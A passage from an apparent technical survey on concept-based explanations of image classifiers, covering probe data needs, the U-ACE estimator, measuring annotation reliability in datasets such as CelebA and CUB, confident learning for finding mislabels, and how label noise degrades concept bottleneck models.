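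De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared two linear probes with three more flexible ones: decision trees, a small neural network, and a "mapping network" that can pick units from several layers. One of the linear probes was among the better performers on average, which suggests that linear probes usually don't miss much. The mapping network was significantly more accurate than the rest on seven of the eight classifiers tested, perhaps because it could use more than one layer. An analyst whose probe fails on a plausible concept should therefore try earlier layers and a more flexible probe before dropping the concept. However, success with a flexible probe is weaker evidence that the classifier represents the concept, because the probe may be computing it from other information in the activations.

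### How much data a concept needs

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on eight classifiers from six datasets, including CUB, with 10 or 11 concepts each. They trained the probes on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

For concepts relevant to the classifier's task, probe accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 images. With 250 images, the probes reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more images and were still clearly less accurate, presumably because training does little to preserve information that the task doesn't require. A probe's failure with several hundred good labels is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't need the concept.

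Finding the examples can take the most work. A balanced set of 250 images needs 125 that show the attribute. If the attribute appears in 1% of the pictures, someone has to look through about 12,500 pictures to find that many. Even CUB has only 278 photographs labeled "red eye", and some of those labels are wrong.

Larger classifiers did not make probing harder. When the researchers scaled up the traffic-sign and train networks while keeping their task accuracy about the same, probe accuracy rose by up to 1.8%. Shrinking the train networks lowered it by 3.9%. Wrong labels had a larger effect than network size. Flipping a random 20% of the training labels lowered accuracy by 9.3% on average, and accuracy fell much faster when more than 30% were flipped.

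### How many concepts people can use

Concept-based methods often use long lists of concepts, such as the bird CBM's 112 attributes or all of Broden's concepts for naming neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts an explanation can contain before people struggle with it.

Participants in three groups saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which were present. The screen showed explanations for four scene classes, and each class's score changed as the participant marked concepts. The participant then guessed which class the model had chosen. The researchers used only photographs for which the correct labels gave the model's class the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would see the right answer. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each class.

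| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of present concepts found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Model's class identified | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last row uses the class that scored highest on the participant's markings. Random guessing would give 25%. The concepts' lead over the examples could easily be due to chance, because most groups had only 25 people and individual results varied widely.

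Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how many of the model's outputs each one explained correctly. Of these participants, 28% preferred 8 concepts, 33% 16, 21% 32 and only 6% 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying at or below 32.

That limit comes mostly from participants' stated preferences. People already found fewer concepts at 16 than at 8, so performance doesn't collapse at 32, and nobody had to recognise concepts from a longer list. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation. The limit applies to what the reader sees, so an analyst can still start with hundreds of attributes and use the sparse linear model to reduce them to twenty.

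### Letting the uncertainty lower the score

A longer starting list makes it more likely that an irrelevant attribute will outscore the one that matters. If each irrelevant attribute independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the right attribute comes first 98% of the time when the list has one irrelevant attribute, but only 36% of the time when it has fifty. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) proposes an estimator, U-ACE, that automatically lowers the scores of doubtful concepts.

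U-ACE needs no concept labels, because a vision-language model scores how well each concept's name fits each probe image. The estimator allows for two kinds of doubt about these scores: the classifier's activations may hold little information about the concept, or the concept may be hard to make out in the picture. Write $\theta_k$ for the angle between the image and the name of concept $k$ in the vision-language model's space. Piratla and colleagues then look for the direction in the classifier's activations that best reproduces the vision-language model's scores for this concept over all the probe images. The angle $\alpha_k$ measures how far the best direction still falls short. Each image gets a concept score $m_k$ and an error $s_k$:

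$$m_k=\cos\theta_k\cos\alpha_k,\qquad s_k=\sin\theta_k\sin\alpha_k$$

If the activations reproduce the scores perfectly, $\alpha_k$ is zero, so the score doesn't change and the error is zero. If they can't reproduce the scores at all, $\alpha_k$ is 90 degrees, so the score becomes zero and the error is large.

U-ACE then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score for a class, $y_i$, from the concept scores of image $i$. Piratla and colleagues derive the weights from a Bayesian prior, which amounts to minimising

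$$\beta\sum_i\big(y_i-w^{\top}m(x_i)\big)^2+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_k\epsilon_k^2\,w_k^2$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the average error of concept $k$, and U-ACE tunes $\beta$ and $\lambda$ on the probe images. Doubling a concept's error quadruples the penalty for the same weight, so the concept needs much stronger evidence to count as important. U-ACE also calculates a standard deviation for each weight and ranks concepts by the weight divided by its standard deviation. A concept that hardly appears in the probe images has a very uncertain weight, so this ratio is near zero.

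The first version of the paper reports tests on a small network that separates red and green pictures from blue and white ones. When the probe images contained no red, most methods other than U-ACE gave "red" the wrong importance. U-ACE gave it a wide margin of error, and the difference between "red" and "green" was no longer significant. Adding dozens of fruit names to the concept list affected U-ACE much less than the other methods.

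Piratla and colleagues also repeated the comparison of ADE20K and Pascal using a scene classifier, 50 scenes and 730 concepts. They converted each importance score to a rank between 0 and 1 and measured how far the ranks moved when the probe dataset changed. The average shift was 0.41 for both TCAV and the linear model on human labels, and 0.19 for U-ACE. U-ACE's ranking was also the closest to the ranking from human labels on both datasets, with an average gap of 0.09 for ADE20K and 0.11 for Pascal.

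Some results are less favourable to U-ACE. One competitor matched its gap on Pascal with one setting and shifted less between datasets with another, though no single setting did both. On CUB, TCAV, which uses the human labels, came closer to the label-based ranking than U-ACE did. On average, only 1.3 of U-ACE's top ten attributes for a species were also in that ranking's top ten. The label-based ranking is itself a doubtful standard, since it shifted by 0.41 between the two scene datasets. U-ACE also does not account for gaps in the vision-language model's knowledge. It seems useful for shortening a long list of attributes, but its results still need checking against human labels.

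### When the right attribute is not on the list

A hypothetical classifier outputs "bathroom" exactly when a picture shows a toilet, but the analyst's list of attributes doesn't include "toilet". Half of the 200 probe images show a toilet. For each listed attribute, the analyst compares how often the classifier outputs "bathroom" on images with and without that attribute.

| Listed attribute | Images with it, toilet present | Images with it, no toilet | "Bathroom" when attribute present | "Bathroom" when attribute absent | Difference |
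|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| towel | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 71% | 38% | 33 points |
| potted plant | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

"Sink" looks like the main reason for the output, although the classifier does not use sinks, because it appears with the missing attribute, "toilet", more often than the other two listed attributes do. If the analyst adds "toilet" to the linear model, "toilet" gets a weight of 1 and all the other weights fall to 0. The error also depends on the probe images. If the 20 sinks without toilets were in kitchens, the difference for "sink" would rise from 60 to 83 points in a probe dataset without kitchens.

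The analyst has some warning here, because "sink" alone reproduces only 80% of the outputs. But a list with several objects that often appear alongside toilets could reproduce nearly all of the outputs and still leave out the real reason for them.

A list without any useful concepts can produce even stranger weights. For the colour network, Piratla and colleagues used only concepts such as "red or blue", which can't separate the classes because it includes a colour from each. One of the standard methods gave "red or blue" a weight of −75.4 and "blue or red" +21.9, although the two phrases mean the same thing. U-ACE gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.

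This can happen when two concept scores are nearly identical. Let $u$ be the feature the classifier uses and $v$ something irrelevant, and suppose the scores are $c_1=0.02u+0.98v$ and $c_2=0.01u+0.99v$. Then $u=99c_1-98c_2$, so an ordinary linear fit gives very large weights to two concepts that barely contain the feature. U-ACE's penalty prevents this, but it would probably not help with the sink. A scene classifier needs sinks to recognise kitchens, so its activations would encode them well and the penalty would be small.

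### Keeping or dropping an attribute

These results suggest five tests for each attribute, starting with the cheapest.

- An annotator should be able to see it in the image. When de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of CUB, they marked an attribute as absent if it wasn't visible, even if the species is known to have it. An attribute that people can only infer from the class name should go.
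- Its definition should fit in one sentence that settles the obvious borderline cases, such as the pushed-up glasses in CelebA. Whether annotators then agree is a matter for measurement.
- It should be frequent enough to supply about 125 images with it and 125 without it for training a probe, plus more for testing. If it is too rare, the analyst can search for extra examples or merge it with a related attribute.
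- A probe should be able to learn it above a score that the analyst states before seeing any explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues would require a higher score than that of the class it explains. Applied strictly, their rule removes "swimming pool" (36.7%) from the explanation of "water park" (38.3%), so it seems better to treat near misses as borderline.
- The reader should recognise it and be able to do something with it. If more than about 32 attributes are left, or 16 for a reader in a hurry, the least useful ones should go first.

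Dropping an attribute has the same effect on the weights as never having listed it. If "toilet" fails the learnability test, its credit may move to "sink". The analyst should therefore publish the dropped attributes with the explanation and state which test each one failed.

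## Measuring how reliable the labels are

Two people may disagree about whether the same face has high cheekbones. In a dataset, one copy of a photograph may have the label "bald" and another copy "not bald". A label may also be false even when everyone applies it consistently. These problems need separate measurements because an attribute can do well on one and badly on another. Wu and colleagues made all three on CelebA.

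| Attribute | Images on which two new annotators disagreed, of 1,000 | Duplicate pairs with conflicting labels, of 5,068 | Inconsistency after correcting for chance | Wrong "yes" labels | Wrong "no" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.130 | 57.4% | 1.0% |
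| No beard | 34 | 119 | 0.077 | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Wearing necklace | 49 | 316 | 0.233 | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 | – | – |
| Pointy nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 | – | – |

### Do annotators agree?

For the first column, two annotators independently labelled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes, looking only at the cropped faces. On high cheekbones, they agreed no more often than if each had guessed at random. Only 12 attributes reached 95% agreement. All of those 12 except "male" describe hair, an accessory or the mouth, and people could settle most disputes about them by pointing at the picture.

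Two annotators can rank faces by cheekbone height in the same order and still often disagree on the labels, because they set different cutoffs for "high". If one labels the top 20% of faces "high" and the other, with the same ranking, labels the top 70% "high", they disagree on half of the faces. Showing them a few example pictures at the boundary would fix this, but it wouldn't help if they ranked the faces differently. Wu and colleagues don't report how often each annotator answered "yes", so it's unclear which problem caused the disagreements.

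Percentage agreement also flatters rare attributes, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators gave their "yes" answers at random. The two annotators agreed on 98.2% of the images for "bald" and 97.7% for "male". If each marked 3% of the faces as bald, roughly the share in CelebA's labels, chance agreement would be 94.2%, so kappa would be only 0.69. For "male", with a share of 44%, chance agreement would be 50.7% and kappa would be 0.95.

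Kappa is itself unstable for rare attributes. If 3% of faces have an attribute, kappa depends heavily on about 30 faces in 1,000, and a few changed answers move it a lot. *Eigenmood Space* (2026), in which two annotators mark concepts in Persian poetry, computes kappa separately for each concept and allows for leaving out extremely rare ones. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four annotators judged whether texts expressed ambition or envy and reached 0.75 for both. The paper calls this substantial agreement, though such verbal grades are only conventions.

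### Does the dataset agree with itself?

CelebA contains duplicates of many photographs because pictures of celebrities circulate widely on the web. According to *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), the copies often differ slightly in crop, compression or contrast. Wu and colleagues used a face recognition network to find very similar images of the same person, then manually removed pairs that showed slightly different moments. The two copies in each remaining pair should have identical labels, but for every attribute, some pairs had conflicting labels.

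The number of conflicts also needs correcting for chance. If $p$ is the share of "yes" labels, random labelling would make a share $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs conflict, so the corrected inconsistency is

$$\frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)\,N_{\text{total}}}$$

For "pointy nose", 2,798 of the 10,136 labels are "yes", so $p$ is 0.276. Random labels would conflict in 2 × 0.276 × 0.724 = 40.0% of the 5,068 pairs, or about 2,026. The actual number is 860, or 17.0%, and 860 divided by 2,026 is 0.425. A value of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means that the labels might as well be random. (Wu and colleagues describe the denominator as the pairs expected to agree, but their results only fit the number expected to differ.)

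The correction can reverse a ranking. "Chubby" has fewer conflicts than "smiling" (159 versus 196), but it's a much rarer label, so its corrected inconsistency is higher (0.240 versus 0.077).

"High cheekbones" has an inconsistency of only 0.136, even though the two new annotators agreed on it no better than chance. Perhaps the labelling company had a rule that the new annotators didn't know, or the same worker often labelled both copies. Either way, the labels aren't arbitrary, but a reader of an explanation may well understand the words differently from the people who applied them.

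If a dataset has no duplicates, different photographs of the same person can partly replace them. Liu and Guo (2018), in *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images*, measure how evenly a person's labels split between "yes" and "no", on a scale from 0 for unanimous labels to 100 for an even split. Someone with 15 "yes" and 5 "no" labels for "big nose" would score 50. This measure only makes sense for lasting attributes, not for ones like an open mouth that can change between photographs. An easier check is to look for labels that contradict each other within one image, such as "no beard" together with "goatee". *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute* (2023) applies such a check to a classifier's outputs.

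### Are the recorded values right?

To estimate accuracy, Wu and colleagues took the 12 attributes with at least 95% agreement and drew at least 500 images with each recorded value. Two people labelled every image independently, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

Of the faces labeled bald, 43.4% were not bald, while only 0.41% of the faces labeled not bald were bald. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. If 3% of the faces are labeled bald, about 98.3% of all the labels for this attribute are correct, yet nearly half the images in a set of faces labeled bald don't belong there as examples of the concept. For "No beard", the "no" labels are the less reliable ones, because a "no" means that the worker claimed to see a beard.

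"Mouth slightly open" is the main exception. Wu and colleagues report an error rate of about 20% for its "yes" labels in their abstract, but for its "no" labels in their results table. The table is almost certainly right, since they then focused their cleaning on the "no" labels and ended up with many more images labeled "yes".

Most of the errors in "bald" probably come from a looser definition rather than careless clicks. The original workers probably applied the label to a wider range of heads than Wu and colleagues did, for example to men with very little hair. The duplicate pairs contain about 306 "bald" labels. If 43% of these were independent slips, the other copy would almost always have the correct "no", and around 130 pairs would conflict, but only 25 did.

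Another check of CelebA gave rather different error rates. For *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) had three evaluators judge 50 "yes" and 50 "no" images per attribute. The evaluators found 85% of the labels correct overall. They rejected only 3 of the 50 "goatee" labels, whereas Wu and colleagues rejected 287 of 500, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. For "mouth slightly open", the evaluators found slightly more errors among the "yes" labels than the "no" labels, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found.

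The two teams must have meant different things by the words, which shows how much an error rate depends on the audit's definition. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the evaluators' subjective opinions. They collected just over 16,000 judgements for about 16,000 label checks across three datasets, which suggests that each image got only one judgement and that the evaluators couldn't check one another.

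The same evaluators rated Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face dataset, at 72%, and MAAD-Face at 91%. MAAD-Face gets its labels from networks trained on the other two datasets, and leaves a label undefined when the network's confidence is too low. About a fifth of its labels are undefined. Leaving out these doubtful cases probably explains much of the high score, but it doesn't make an attribute less subjective. "Attractive" reached 100% in MAAD-Face, although the two annotators in Wu and colleagues' test disagreed about it on 377 of 1,000 faces.

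### Where the errors come from

Wu and colleagues call their account of the causes speculative because the labelling procedure is undocumented. Still, their examples suggest five causes, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague definition | One annotator counts a scarf or visor as a hat and the other doesn't | Write a rule and add example pictures |
| Borderline case | The lips may or may not be touching, or a beard is very short | Set a threshold and expect some disagreement to remain |
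| Hidden part | A microphone covers the mouth | Record "not visible" |
| Different crop | The full photograph shows a necklace, but the cropped one doesn't | Show annotators exactly what the classifier receives |
| Plain slip | Someone marks a full head of hair as "bald" | Have a second person label the image |

An annotator who made a slip will usually correct it on a second look. If both annotators keep their conflicting answers, the problem is more likely the attribute's definition. It's worth asking both for their reasons, because adding annotators averages out slips but doesn't settle disagreements about what the definition covers, such as whether it includes scarves.

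Cropping may explain part of the high error rate for necklaces. Wu and colleagues counted a necklace as absent if it was outside the cropped face. If CelebA's workers saw the full photographs, as Wu and colleagues suspect, many of their "yes" labels were right for those photographs but are still wrong for a classifier that receives only the crop.

Hidden parts need a separate "not visible" value because neither "yes" nor "no" is right. If the Blue Jay with its head tucked under its wing is labelled "no" for "black bill", a black-billed bird is counted as a counterexample. Labelling it "yes" adds an example of a black bill to the data even though the image doesn't show one. If some annotators choose "no" because they can't see the bill and others choose "yes" because they know the species, their disagreement will look like a dispute about colour. With a "not visible" value, researchers can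 leave the image out for that attribute and still use its other labels.

"Not visible" also differs from "unsure". An annotator who can't see the bill gets no information about it from the picture, while one who sees a dark grey bill may not know whether it counts as black. CheXpert, a dataset of chest x-rays, has separate values for "unknown" and "uncertain". But its "uncertain" label mixes human doubt with doubt that arose when the dataset's makers extracted the labels, according to *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023).

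### Cleaning one attribute

Wu and colleagues chose "mouth slightly open" to find out whether better labels would change what a network learns. They first wrote a more detailed definition. A mouth with a cigarette or straw in it, for instance, counts as open even if the lips touch everywhere else. Then they worked in rounds:

1. Label a subset of the images by hand.
2. Train several classifiers, each on a different random part of that subset.
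3. Run all of them on the remaining images and group these by how many classifiers gave the same answer.
4. Check a sample from each group with high agreement, and accept the group's labels if fewer than 5% of them are wrong.
5. Label the small groups with low agreement by hand, and send the large ones to the next round.

To clean the labels, people looked at 60,858 images, or 30% of the dataset. The cleaning removed 166 unusable images, marked 797 as "not visible", and raised the share labeled as showing an open mouth from 48.3% to 63.4%. Wu and colleagues have published the new labels.

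The number of "yes" labels grew by 29,990, which is more than expected from the audit. Its error rate of 20.9% among 104,657 "no" labels implies about 21,800 mistakes. Either the detailed definition of an open mouth was broader than the one used in the audit, or the classifiers changed some labels that had been right.

They trained four networks on each set of labels:

| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
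|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.0–94.2% |
| Original | Cleaned | 85.2–86.0% |
| Cleaned | Original | 85.3–86.1% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.2–95.5% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the cleaned labels led to higher accuracy than anyone had reported for this attribute. This is fairly weak evidence, because each model in that comparison was tested on its own version of the labels. Accuracy dropped by about nine points whenever the training and test labels came from different versions, which is more informative because it shows that the networks learned two different concepts with the same name.

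The audit also shows that the original errors follow a pattern. By its figures, about 11.6% of the original labels are wrong. If nothing in the image predicted these errors, even a network that always judged the mouth correctly would match only about 88% of the original labels. The networks matched 94%, so they must have learned to reproduce many of the mistakes. Average heat maps for one of the networks support this conclusion. They concentrated on the mouth when the network was trained on the cleaned labels, but showed no clear focus there when it was trained on the original ones.

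### What annotators know about their own doubt

CUB's annotators marked how certain they were of their answers ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely"), but dropping the unsure answers hardly makes the labels more reliable. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared image-level labels with the class-level labels that most studies use, and found that they agreed 82–84% of the time, however much certainty was required.

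Much of the 82–84% agreement could also be due to chance. If a fifth of the labels were "yes" in both versions, chance alone would produce 68% agreement. A study called SUB found a match of only 57.5% on a set of 17 attributes.

A confident worker may disagree with the class-level label because the worker is wrong, or because the bird doesn't look like the rest of its species. *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, by Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, describes a different bird dataset in which experts split species into "visual categories" because males, females and young birds can look quite different. The same experts went through CUB and found 494 images labeled with the wrong species, about 4.4% of the dataset. For 252 of these, the right species isn't in CUB. Class-level labels give each mislabeled image the attributes of the wrong species,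 though some of those attributes will still be correct because related species share many of them.

Adding more workers doesn't always make labels more reliable. Van Horn and colleagues asked people to identify sparrows from 37 options, and the combined vote of ten Mechanical Turk workers was still wrong more than 30% of the time. A single answer from an experienced birdwatcher was more accurate. But when the task was to click on the parts of a bird, the paid workers did as well as the birdwatchers. Concept labels probably involve both kinds of task, because almost anyone can find a bill but telling rufous from red takes some practice.

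A mark such as "probably" is also hard to use, because it doesn't record how probable the worker thought the answer was, or which alternative they had in mind. Someone who is unsure whether a bill is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it isn't rounded. To get this information, Collins and colleagues built an interface in which people select every plausible option and drag a bar to give each a probability. They recruited 89 people online, and each person described two birds from CUB's test set using all 28 attribute groups. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 sets of these *soft labels*.

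Soft labels are only useful if the probabilities mean something. An annotator is *calibrated* if the attributes they rate at 70% turn out to be present 70% of the time. Collins and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups the answers by stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average probability the annotator gave in that group, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those answers that were correct. If an annotator gives 80% to each of fifty attributes and thirty of them are present, the gap between $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ is 20 points.

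Most annotators were reasonably well calibrated, but the many easy zeros, such as "purple" for a brown bird, improved their scores. People tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. They rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even when it was appropriate, and often rounded a likely answer up to 100. Answers also clustered at 50, the interface's default value, so a 50 may mean that the annotator was unsure or just didn't touch the bar.

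The test may understate the annotators' accuracy for two reasons. The "correct" answers were CUB's labels averaged over each species, so an annotator who accurately described a bird that was unusual for its species lost points. Also, concept-based models had got about half of the images wrong, and those images are probably harder for people too.

### When the annotators are doctors

Expert annotators can disagree even though they should know what the terms mean. *SkinCon* (2023) is a set of photographs of skin disease that dermatologists labelled with 48 concepts. As a first check, a dermatologist reviewed 323 images and confirmed 1,056 of 1,082 concept annotations (97.6%). That is about three annotations per image, so the review seems to have covered only the concepts marked as present, which means it could not find concepts the annotators had missed.

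Two other dermatologists then labelled 956 images from scratch. They agreed with the existing labels 94% of the time, and 92% on the images from Fitzpatrick17k, the larger of the two collections that SkinCon draws on. *DermKG* (2026) reports that those images have an average of 3.11 concepts each. If the 92% counts all 48 yes/no labels, the dermatologists differed from the existing labels on about 3.8 concepts per image, which is more than the average number marked as present. If all concepts were equally common, chance alone would give 87.9% agreement, so kappa would be about 0.34. The true value is probably lower, because some concepts are much rarer than others and chance agreement is higher for those.

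The labels may still be useful. Agreement may be good for a few common concepts and poor for the rest, which an overall percentage can't show. Fitzpatrick17k also contains many near-duplicates. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) removed them, which cut the labelled images from 3,230 to 2,217. One could compare the labels of such copies before discarding them, as Wu and colleagues did for CelebA.

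### Letting a classifier find the suspicious labels

Checking every label by hand is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for ways to identify the labels most likely to be wrong, which people can then check first. In *Automated Label Noise Identification for Facial Attribute Recognition*, Speth and Hand (2019) proposed an automatic method for finding wrong labels in CelebA. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*, Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) adapted *confident learning*, which Northcutt and colleagues had introduced for images with a single class label, to data with multiple labels per example.

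The method needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier must not have been trained on the images whose labels it predicts, since it might have memorised those labels. To avoid this, one can split the dataset into, say, four parts and predict the labels for each part with a classifier trained on the other three.

For each attribute, confident learning computes the average predicted probability of "yes" among the images labelled "yes". It flags an image labelled "no" as a likely error if the image's predicted probability of "yes" exceeds this average. If the average for "necklace" is 0.6, an image labelled "no" with a probability of 0.75 is flagged, but one with 0.55 isn't. The same rule, with "yes" and "no" swapped, finds doubtful "yes" labels. Using the average as the threshold compensates for a classifier that generally predicts low probabilities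 for a rare attribute.

To decide which images people should check first, Thyagarajan and colleagues give each label a score equal to the probability that the classifier assigns to the recorded value:

$$s=b\,p+(1-b)(1-p)$$

Here $b$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes". They combine the scores of all the labels on an image into a weighted average. If there are more than two labels, the lowest score counts for 80% and the next lowest for 16%. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.212. One very suspicious label is enough to put an image near the top of the list, and a second moves it higher.

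They tried this on a few CelebA attributes, including "eyeglasses", "no beard" and "wearing necklace". They found at least one wrong label in 15 of 100 random images and in 67 of the 100 images with the lowest scores. A reviewer who only has time to check 100 images would therefore find about 4.5 times as many mislabeled images by starting with the lowest scores as by choosing at random.

Thyagarajan and colleagues extrapolate from 15 mislabelled images in a sample of 100 to over 30,000 in the whole of CelebA. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, or roughly 19,000 to 47,000 images. The estimate also covers only a few attributes. By Wu and colleagues' error rates, "wearing necklace" alone would be wrong on about 13% of the images, so the number with an error in at least one of the 40 attributes is probably much higher.

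A larger problem is that the method can only flag a label if the classifier predicts a different value. Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends on the true value and not on other features of the image, which fits accidental slips but not mistakes caused by misunderstanding a definition. The predictions of networks trained on the original "mouth slightly open" labels differed from only 6% of those labels, while about 11.6% were wrong. Even if all the labels in that 6% were wrong, nearly half of the mistakes would have been missed, so a short list of flagged labels is not evidence that a dataset is clean.

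### A short audit

An audit of one attribute needs two annotators, a written definition and a few hundred images. The number of images depends on how precise the estimate of the error rate has to be. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error, in percentage points.

| Images checked | True error rate 5% | True error rate 20% | True error rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6 | ±11 | ±14 |
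| 100 | ±4 | ±8 | ±10 |
| 200 | ±3 | ±6 | ±7 |
| 500 | ±2 | ±4 | ±4 |

For most purposes, 200 images labeled "yes" and 200 labeled "no" are probably enough. Drawing the two groups separately is best, because a simple random sample would contain too few "yes" labels when the attribute is rare.

1. Give the annotators the definition, and allow the answers "yes", "no" and "not visible". Prepare the images exactly as the classifier will receive them, and remove duplicates from the sample.
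2. Have both annotators label 100 images independently, half of them recorded as "yes", without seeing the recorded values. Sort the disagreements by cause, and revise the definition if it's to blame.
3. Draw 200 new images with each recorded value and have both annotators label them independently. Report the full table of their answers along with kappa, because this sample contains far more "yes" images than the dataset does, and kappa depends on that share.
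4. Settle the disagreements by discussion and compare the result with the recorded labels. Report the error rates for "yes" and "no" separately, along with the share of images on which the attribute isn't visible.
5. Compare the labels of any duplicates in the dataset, and correct the number of conflicts for chance.
6. If the error rate is too high, use a classifier to rank the remaining labels and check the most suspicious ones. Don't include these in the error estimate, since they were chosen for being likely to be wrong.

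For 20 attributes, steps 2 to 4 require 10,000 judgements from each annotator. At ten seconds each, that's about 28 hours, not counting the discussions. If there isn't time, it seems better to audit the attributes that matter most in the explanation than to check a handful of images for every attribute.

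## What wrong labels do to an explanation and how to limit the damage

Suppose 5% of the images in a dataset show an attribute, and random mistakes flip 20% of its labels. Out of 1,000 images, 50 show the attribute, and 40 of these keep their correct "yes". Of the 950 images without it, 190 are wrongly marked "yes". That makes 230 images marked "yes", or 23%, and only about 17% of those show the attribute. The "no" labels are almost all correct, with 10 mistakes among 770.

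If a share $p$ of the images show the attribute and mistakes flip a share $\gamma$ of the labels, the share of "yes" labels that are true is

$$\frac{p(1-\gamma)}{p(1-\gamma)+(1-p)\gamma}$$

| Labels flipped | Attribute on 5% of images | On 20% | On 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 80% |
| 40% | 7% | 27% | 60% |

Rare attributes suffer most from labeling mistakes. Most images lack the attribute, so wrongly labeling even a small fraction of them "yes" can make a large share of the "yes" labels wrong. The audited error rates for "bald" in CelebA imply that annotators wrongly marked only about 1.3% of the faces that weren't bald, yet this made 43% of the "bald" labels wrong.

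### Flipping labels on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label with a set probability and trained CBMs on the noisy labels. They used CUB with 112 attributes and AwA2 with 85. The concept predictor *g* was a standard image network, and *f*, which predicts the class from the concepts, was a single linear layer. In the main experiments, they trained *g* and *f* independently.

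| Labels flipped | CUB: task accuracy | CUB: concept accuracy | AwA2: task accuracy | AwA2: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

At 40% label noise, the bird model still got 85.4% of the concepts right but only 4.0% of the species. The concept accuracy is worse than it looks, because it means about 16 wrong concepts per photograph, compared with 4 without noise. A model that always answered "no" would probably score around 80%, since any one species lacks most of the attributes.

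Random label flips did much less damage on AwA2 than on CUB. AwA2 has hundreds of images per class, compared with about 30 training images per species in CUB, so the flips have more chance to average out.

Park and colleagues also replaced class labels with random other classes. This did little harm, and flipping concept labels alone was almost as bad as corrupting both. They attribute this to the simplicity of *f*, which can't easily fit wrong class labels. The right species is also easier to find than the right yes/no answer at the same error rate. When 40% of labels are wrong, the right species still has 60% of the labels and each of the other 199 has about 0.2%, while the right yes/no answer leads by only 60 to 40.

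Correcting the concepts by hand couldn't fully repair the models trained on noisy labels. With every concept set to its true value, the bird model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy. The models trained with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% noise reached 98.4%, 95.7%, 89.4% and 53.1%. Once every concept is correct, only *f* can cause an error, so the flipped labels must have badly damaged *f* at 40% noise. A few wrong corrections by a user barely affected the clean model but greatly reduced the accuracy of the noisy ones.

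A damaged *f* also gives the reader the wrong reasons for a prediction. For Le Conte's Sparrow, the clean model's largest weights belonged to attributes such as "white upperparts" and "grey back". The order was mostly the same at 20% noise. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight and irrelevant attributes had large weights.

### The concept alignment score

Concept accuracy only checks the final yes or no, so Park and colleagues also report the concept alignment score, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022. It measures whether images with similar internal representations of a concept also have the same label for it. One takes the model's representation of, say, "blue upperparts" for every image, sorts the images into clusters of similar representations, and computes

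$$h=1-\frac{H(c\mid\text{cluster})}{H(c)}$$

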